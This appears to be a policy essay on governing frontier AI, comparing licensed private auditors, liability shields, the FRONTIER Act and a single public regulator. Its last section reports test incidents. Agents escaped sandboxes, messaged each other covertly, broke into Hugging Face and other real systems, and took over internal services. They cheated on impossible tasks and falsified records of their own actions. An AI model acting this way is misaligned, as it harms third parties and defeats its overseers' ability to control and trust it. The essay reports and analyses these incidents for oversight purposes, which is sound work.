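Hadfield thinks a regulatory market would fix two problems. Governments don't know enough to write technical rules for AI, because most of the knowledge is inside the companies. Governments have therefore left the rules largely to developers and industry standards bodies, which then decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, the government would make that decision and private firms would supply the expertise. Hadfield thinks testing AI is a research problem that needs a lot of private capital, which she expects competition to attract.

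Her closest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. The authority is a precedent for private regulation under public supervision, but it has no competitors, so it provides little evidence about competition, the new part of the proposal.

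Judging private regulators by outcomes may be harder than Hadfield suggests. Officials can count crashes by driverless cars without understanding the software, but they cannot judge a regulator by counting biological attacks, because years might pass without one and a single attack would be too many. They would have to judge the regulator's tests instead, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare them. Hadfield accepts that the government would need some technical capacity, and that the model depends on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators.

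The market would also be tiny. Suppose three private regulators served six frontier developers. Each would have about two customers, and losing one could halve its income. If the government closed one regulator, the other two would have to take on unfamiliar models at short notice, so officials might hesitate.

### Ball's bargain

Dean Ball's proposal of April 2025 borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but makes the scheme voluntary. To persuade developers to join, Ball offers a liability shield, a legal protection from some lawsuits. He was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has since turned his proposal into model legislation. The bargain has seven terms:

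- A legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
- Developers can choose to seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits each developer once a year.
- Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
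- The commission periodically audits and relicenses each private body.
- A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent cannot use the shield.
- The private body can take the shield away from a developer that breaks its standards.
- The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that was itself negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its shield. Ball intends this to prevent a race to the bottom. A developer would hesitate to choose the most lenient body, because a disaster at another of that body's customers could expose it to lawsuits too.

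He calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. A commission that had to remove protection from half the industry to punish one bad auditor would face great pressure to overlook the auditor's failings. The auditor's other customers would also have a reason to help hide them. A statute would also have to settle whether the victims of the disaster could sue, or only the victims of later ones.

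The shield is fairly narrow. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and attacked strangers, and civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. Ball also suggests ways to narrow it further, such as limiting the full shield to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, courts could apply a rebuttable presumption, assuming that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise.

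Some people think tort law would reduce harm better than private auditors, and with less intervention. Ball's answer is to let developers choose and see which system they prefer. But a developer's choice would mostly show how much it feared being sued. If victims can rarely prove which model an attacker used, developers have little to fear from lawsuits, and so little reason to accept an auditor in exchange for protection from them.

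### What legislatures have done

American legislators have taken up parts of both proposals. Most of their measures call the licensed private bodies "independent verification organisations". AI Frontiers describes the measures in Connecticut, California and Virginia, and *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, describes a bill in Ohio.

| Measure | Terms | Latest status |
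|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | In a pilot lasting several years, the consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Developers would have gained a liability shield by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general | Failed in the 2025–26 session |
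| Virginia's study | A state commission is to study verification organisations for AI | Legislature has ordered the study |
| Ohio's bill | Courts would presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed verification organisation | Introduced |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation | Before a House committee in September 2026 |

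Only the California bill came close to Ball's full shield. Connecticut and Ohio chose weaker rewards, which leave more for a court to decide.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

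The bill's duties grow with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. This second duty is much more important, because a company could pass the annual audit by keeping very modest promises.

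"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that one incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would do the weighing themselves when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

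The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verification organisations. Each organisation would have to report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could then restrict or suspend work on the model, at first for up to 45 days and later for renewable periods of 90 days. The verification organisation would not have this power itself.

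The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, the organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, which the developer then failed to make. This gives the organisation a good reason to record problems in writing.

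The people harmed would have much less power over a careless verification organisation. They could not sue it over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The summary from Trahan's office does not mention this immunity. It describes no liability shield for developers and says generally applicable laws would remain in force.

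The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. Ball had warned in 2025 that such thresholds go out of date, because many would have missed the first models trained to reason step by step. The bill partly addresses this by counting later rounds of training towards the total. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

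The bill would also pre-empt state law, so states could not impose new duties on developers to report, audit or verify catastrophic risks. The sponsors want one national standard. ARI replies that pre-emption would begin at once and never expire, while the market for verification organisations would take years to develop. The bill's timetable partly supports this. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have at least a year from the first licence to hire a verification organisation.

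Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, hoped a committee would take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). That month, *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Other AI bills were also moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

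### Auditors under the White House Accord

Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September, company executives signed the voluntary White House Accord, and all six signatories have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

Little is known about the standards the auditors will apply. The only ones with a deadline are minimum standards for internal controls, which each company will write for itself by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time may therefore have to wait a month for its client to finish them. As announced, the accord calls for outside auditors but leaves out the two features that Hadfield relies on to keep them honest: a public safety outcome to verify and a licence that they can lose.

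### When the audited company pays

Under the accord and most of the bills, the developer would choose and pay its auditor, which is why AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. They chose 233 at random and changed the rules for them in three ways:

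- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the factory.
- Independent technical staff went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements.

In the second year, these factories' auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but worthwhile fall.

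The experiment shows that auditors' honesty depended heavily on how they were assigned, paid and checked. Because the researchers made the changes together, it cannot show how much each change contributed.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to attract customers, but argues that they would have a reason not to be lenient, because a firm would lose all its business if the government found that it had failed. She also expects private firms to have more money and expertise than public regulators, and so to be harder to mislead. Gujarat gives some reason for doubt, since its auditors already needed the regulator's approval and this had not kept them honest. A licence is only a strong incentive if officials are likely to discover bad work.

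The FRONTIER Act would partly match the Gujarat rules. It would forbid developers and their annual auditors to have a financial interest in each other, and ban payments that depend on the audit's result. Officials would set the conflict-of-interest rules for verification organisations. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but officials would not have to do this regularly or at random. The developer would still choose the auditor, so an unfavourable audit could cost the auditor next year's contract.

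The lesson about incentives from Gujarat probably applies well to AI. Even with six developers and three verification organisations, random assignment would stop any of the three from winning customers by being lenient. A common pool would be easy to set up, since the bill already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of registering them.

The repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI models. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. A repeat assessment could show that an auditor had skipped a test or misreported a result, though it would be less reliable for showing that the auditor had chosen the wrong test.

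AI companies may not respond to audits as the factories did, either. The factories' audit reports went to a regulator that could shut the factories down, so an honest report was a serious threat. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a comparable power over dangerous models, but the accord relies on the companies themselves to act on what their auditors find.

Copying Gujarat would also change Hadfield's proposal. If the government assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose their own, and private regulators could not win customers by inventing cheaper and better tests. The government could restore some competition by assigning more work to auditors whose findings held up when re-checked. Auditors would then compete to please the government, which seems safer than competing to please developers, but officials would again have to be able to recognize good testing.

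### Many auditors and one licensing authority

Licensing several private auditors adds centres of oversight. In Ball's scheme, a private body could take away a developer's liability shield without anyone else's approval, a stronger sanction than most outside evaluators have today.

But each developer would normally hire only one auditor. The auditors would divide the industry among themselves, much as town police and county sheriffs divided night duty in Elinor Ostrom's police research, and their powers would hardly overlap. Hadfield expects rivals to watch one another anyway, because each has an interest in exposing competitors that mislead the government. The FRONTIER Act would add some overlap of a different kind by letting state attorneys general sue developers for penalties and opt in to receive the verification organisations' reports. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would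 put a state's lawsuit on hold.

A single government would also license all the auditors and could revoke their licences, which is closer to decentralisation than to polycentric governance. Ball tries to limit this power by having the commission judge applicants only on their technical ability and giving it no broad authority to make rules. This would make the auditors more independent, but one policy change at the commission could still affect all of them.

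Adding auditors creates more centres of oversight, but the liability shield takes power away from the courts. If a certified developer had been merely careless, victims of misuse could not ask a jury whether the auditor's standards were too low. Professional bodies would also have fewer facts from trials to act on, and insurers would have less liability to cover. Ball's full shield might therefore add several weak centres of oversight while weakening a strong one. A rebuttable presumption does much less damage, since a claimant with good evidence can still win.

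Supporters reply that the scheme separates roles that developers now combine. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the point is to make the builder, the tester and the standard-setter three separate bodies. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also defend the government's central role. They argue that only a government can decide for the public how much risk is acceptable, and that only a licence the government can withdraw distinguishes independent oversight from industry self-regulation.

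Supporters of licensed private auditors also argue that verification would help other authorities do their work. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and public bodies could refuse to buy unverified models. This supports the case for polycentric oversight only if insurers, public bodies and courts remain free to disagree with the auditor. For example, a court that had to accept a certificate as proof of reasonable care would no longer be a separate check.

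Hadfield and Freedman's most polycentric suggestion is that countries without their own experts could admit only AI models verified by an auditor licensed somewhere in a trusted international network. Because several governments would issue licences, no single government could weaken every auditor. The FRONTIER Act, however, would make oversight within the United States less polycentric. A state that found the federally licensed auditors too lenient could not require developers to hire stricter ones, though Connecticut's pilot might survive because it is voluntary for developers.

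## The case for one public regulator

Courts award damages after an injury and professional boards discipline engineers after a complaint, which is too late if the harm cannot be undone. Supporters of a single public regulator want an authority that can inspect every frontier developer, stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, and make all developers slow down together.

### Harms that nobody can undo

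The threat of damages works best for losses that money can roughly compensate for, such as a stolen payroll. No payment would restore the victims of an engineered pandemic. A court can order a developer to stop before harm occurs, but only if someone with standing brings evidence of the danger, and the developer is usually in the best position to see it.

Gaps in coverage also matter more for catastrophes than for everyday harms. Suppose six developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a global disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5.9 per cent. If five of them cut their risk to 0.1 per cent under voluntary oversight and the sixth ignores it, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent, and the sixth developer accounts for two-thirds of the remaining risk. If the sixth made the same cut, the chance would fall to 0.6 per cent. On these invented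 figures, a modest check that reaches every developer does more good than several extra checks on the five willing ones.

A regulator that acts in advance will make mistakes too. It might delay a safe model that would have sped up medical research, and some patients could die waiting. But it can lift the delay when it learns more, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. This is a good reason to require advance checks for a short list of extreme dangers, but a poor reason to make companies seek permission for every new chatbot feature.

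### The penalty for slowing down first

A developer that pauses for safety work bears most of the cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Suppose two developers each expect $50 billion in profit. If only one pauses, it loses $20 billion of business to the other. Each pause also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $5 billion to each developer. The table shows what one developer can expect, in billions of dollars.

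| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 60 | 35 |
| Developer continues | 75 | 50 |

A developer gains by continuing development whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and each ends up with $50 billion instead of the $60 billion it would have had from a joint pause. A regulator that made both pause would leave both better off.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Dario Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his own company was winning, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

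Companies sometimes slow down on their own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, so investors did not punish it for the delay.

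Still, Anthropic has committed itself to much less than it wants the law to require. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. That gap is roughly what one would expect if the race argument is right.

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and he writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practices. The Ostroms hoped for this kind of copying between independent bodies, but the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he still wants legislation.

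Rival laboratories could also bind one another by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that limits on training and release should take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed, so that none has to go first. They concede that a company facing a costly halt could withdraw or move the work to another country.

A national regulator could also end the race at home without ending it abroad. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concludes that any practical plan to slow AI needs a policy on China. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and seeking a deal under which both countries would test models before release.

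### Who can stop a training run

Many bodies with partial powers may be unable, even together, to stop a developer. A professional board could suspend the engineer leading a training run, but the developer could appoint another. An insurer could cancel the developer's policy. An outside evaluator could publish a warning, but a developer under pressure from its rivals might ignore it.

Anthropic cites bank supervision as the model for its plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan copies the supervisor's presence inside the bank but leaves out what makes the supervisor effective. The state or an industry levy pays a bank supervisor, so the bank cannot cut off its funding after a disagreement. The supervisor also has escalating sanctions, known in advance, that start with a question, then a warning, then an order. Ultimately,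 it can freeze a product, block a dividend, make the bank raise more capital or withdraw its licence.

Bank supervisors constantly use milder measures, such as warnings, and very rarely use their strongest one. But the milder measures depend on the strongest one, because a bank can safely ignore a warning if it knows that no order will follow.

The proposal for AI would let a supervisor halt training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment. Developers would have a right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, so that others could review them.

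The same authors still favour several centres of oversight. They want the supervisor to have a power that the other centres lack. This is compatible with polycentric governance as long as the supervisor cannot overrule or abolish the other centres.

### What a central authority could do under current plans

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to make them and would publish its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

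OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI a central inspector with no power to stop anything, and Congress could weaken it further by underfunding it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, also objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", on which its proposed rules for evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend. CAISI would have to develop many of the missing tests together with the companies it was testing.

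Anthropic (2026) offered legislators a range of stronger options in its framework, also published in June. A government agency could act if a developer had not completed its required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, legislators could require the agency to ask a court for each remedy and bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

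In November, Amodei went further and proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wanted government to be able to block training as well as release if a model's capabilities outran its safety and security. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but it didn't specify a role for government or a way to enforce the limits.

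Anthropic does not want regulation to replace the courts. Its June framework would give developers that comply with federal rules neither immunity nor a favourable presumption under state law. This rules out both Ball's liability shield and the milder protection in Ohio's bill. Amodei repeated in November that compliance should not protect companies from liability.

The European Commission already has many of the powers that Anthropic proposes. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fines.

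| Plan or law | Who tests the models | Power over release | Power over training | Effect of compliance on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Recommendations only | None | No blanket protection |
| Anthropic's June options | The developer and an outside evaluator | Can ban further releases, perhaps only through a court | None listed | No protection |
| Amodei's November proposal | A government agency or testers it licenses | Can block | Can block | No protection |
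| European Commission | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | No power to license training runs | The AI Act leaves damages claims to other laws |

A regulator with power only over releases could have done nothing about the July break-in, which happened during OpenAI's tests. Of these four proposals, only Amodei's would clearly let an authority step in during testing.

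The Commission's powers also depend on what companies tell it. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the scope of this requirement is uncertain. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

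None of the American plans is law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did passed. An inspector like OpenAI's is therefore much more likely in the near term than an agency that can stop training.

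The industry may also create its own central body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one to test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is also Hadfield's closest precedent. An industry body would centralize testing, but without a statute it could bind only companies that chose to join.

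### When one authority works better than many

The best comparison of centralised and fragmented oversight concerns international bodies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at the history of treaties and organisations on trade, climate and other matters.

One argument for centralisation is that separate agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No body had the authority to settle the conflict between protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change, and governments took decades to fix it. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might break its rules. A single body is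 also cheaper to deal with, which helps poorer countries and charities take part, and it reduces competition between organisations for the same few AI experts.

However, central bodies can be slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. Negotiators must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. For example, they made the Paris climate agreement much weaker so that the United States could join.

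Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be beneficial if it is well designed and covers a coherent set of issues. A bad one may be worse than fragmentation, because it can block something better. They suggest guarding against this with regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which make rules expire unless they are renewed.

A national AI regulator would avoid some of these difficulties, since Congress can bind every American developer without their consent. Testing frontier models for a few catastrophic dangers is also a fairly coherent task for one agency. A single agency that covered everything from biased hiring software to engineered pathogens would be much harder to justify on this evidence.

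### How single regulators fail

The Ostroms' followers can reply that companies have much to gain from capturing a regulator strong enough to stop a developer, and that a central body gives lobbyists a single target. However, Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that having many bodies favours companies rich enough to send people to all of them.

Developers are already helping to write the rules. In autumn 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices, and it leaked. The company's head of federal affairs said policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the terms unacceptable even as a compromise. Companies often draft legislation, but a mistake or favour in a sole regulator's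 founding statute would affect the oversight of every developer.

A regulator may also know too little to do its job without the company's help. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash, followed by the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Having several independent authorities helped then, but many of them had earlier relied on the American approval.

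FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad powers over Credit Suisse. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it had raised concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023, and FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening. The power to stop a company is of little use if the official who holds it fears the consequences of using it, and halting a leading AI developer would be at least as daunting as closing a large bank.

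If a single regulator approves a bad safety test, every developer can pass it and release a dangerous model. Oversight by several bodies avoids this only if they use different tests.

These failures weaken the case for having only one regulator, but not the case for giving regulators the power to stop a developer. More than one body could hold that power. Before a rocket launch, the controller polls each station, and any of them can hold the rocket by answering "no-go". A similar rule for AI would protect the public even if a developer had captured one of the bodies, but it would also cause more unnecessary delays.

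Anthropic's framework would limit those delays by letting the agency impose a temporary stop at once if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The stop would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

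## Whether outsiders can learn what happens inside AI developers

An authority that can stop a developer still has to know when to do so. Supporters of dispersed oversight think that courts, insurers, professional bodies and auditors each get information in different ways, so a developer would struggle to hide a danger from all of them. Critics reply that the important facts are in the developer's records, and that outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, and most of it favours the critics.

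### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another, but they got out. The table draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident in August.

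| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training swapped messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using a shared message board | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and shut it down. Tests resumed two days later | The security team |
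| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Everyone |

The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May had the most useful information, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers grasped its wider significance only after "a July audit". OpenAI's own account describes a security investigation, in which staff found that login details the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

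On 17 July, before it made that connection, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

A developer can therefore leave outsiders uninformed without hiding anything. If an inspector had questioned OpenAI's security leaders on 6 July, the leaders could have answered honestly and still left out the most important fact. The inspector would have had to talk to more junior staff or search the records to learn it.

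Supporters of dispersed oversight can point out that Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it three days before OpenAI's alert. Its investigators had also found traces of OpenAI's systems. But they could not explain why the agents had attacked, so everyone had to wait for OpenAI to do so. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, drew attention to the warnings OpenAI had missed.

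### METR's six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

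These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, and the investigators praised its staff for answering questions openly. So voluntary access can reveal a good deal. But it came with limits:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well it had investigated or whether its planned fixes would work.
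- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

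The investigators had planned to stay for two days. They began with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them a much fuller set. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that Greenblatt said the investigators' understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during the last visit. If the work had ended after two days, the public would have had a worse account, even though nobody had acted in bad faith.

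The investigators also had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, though agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

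METR took no fee, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But outside investigators with no legal right of access depend on developers to invite them back. METR's investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

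Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI excluded from the investigation the subjects that matter most to other authorities. A court would want to know whether the company took reasonable care, and an insurer would want to know whether its safeguards worked. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigating models' behaviour rather than managers' decisions could help the company build its defence.

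In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published its own assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. It also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

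Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticize the UN's AI panel for treating a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But the panel had little independent evidence about OpenAI's management, because METR, its main outside source on the incident, had agreed not to examine management.

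### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, found the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

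The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). So for about three months, the evidence was in Anthropic's records, where a one-day search could have found it, and no victim had any reason to sue or make an insurance claim.

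A spot check would easily miss such rare events. If each of the three incidents had occupied a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A 95 per cent chance would have required reading about 89,000. An outside evaluator therefore needs to be able to search the whole collection. Anthropic later ran such a search on a much larger scale and raised its count to four incidents, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes.

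In a smaller case, the delay was long even though the affected party was a public authority. In July 2026 a Claude model under evaluation sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable. The police had the tip but no way of knowing that an AI developer's test had produced it.

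Developers' published safety reports can also be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a report in which Anthropic corrected an earlier one. The newer report also describes a separate failure, which Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had been using its models without permission, through a route that had stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. Supporters of dispersed oversight can cite this case, because an outsider knew something the developer didn't.

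### What each authority could find out for itself

Courts have the strongest tool among the private routes. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A claimant could ask for the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed whether to stop the test in June, which was outside METR's terms. But discovery starts only after somebody has sued, and usually after a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

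Information that a claimant obtains may also never become public. Judges often order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, and a private settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out at trial, as it did in the Character.AI cases. American law protects much of the work done for a company's lawyers from disclosure. OpenAI reports that it hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and other experts to assist its lawyers after the break-in, so claimants may find it hard to get some of the most detailed technical analysis.

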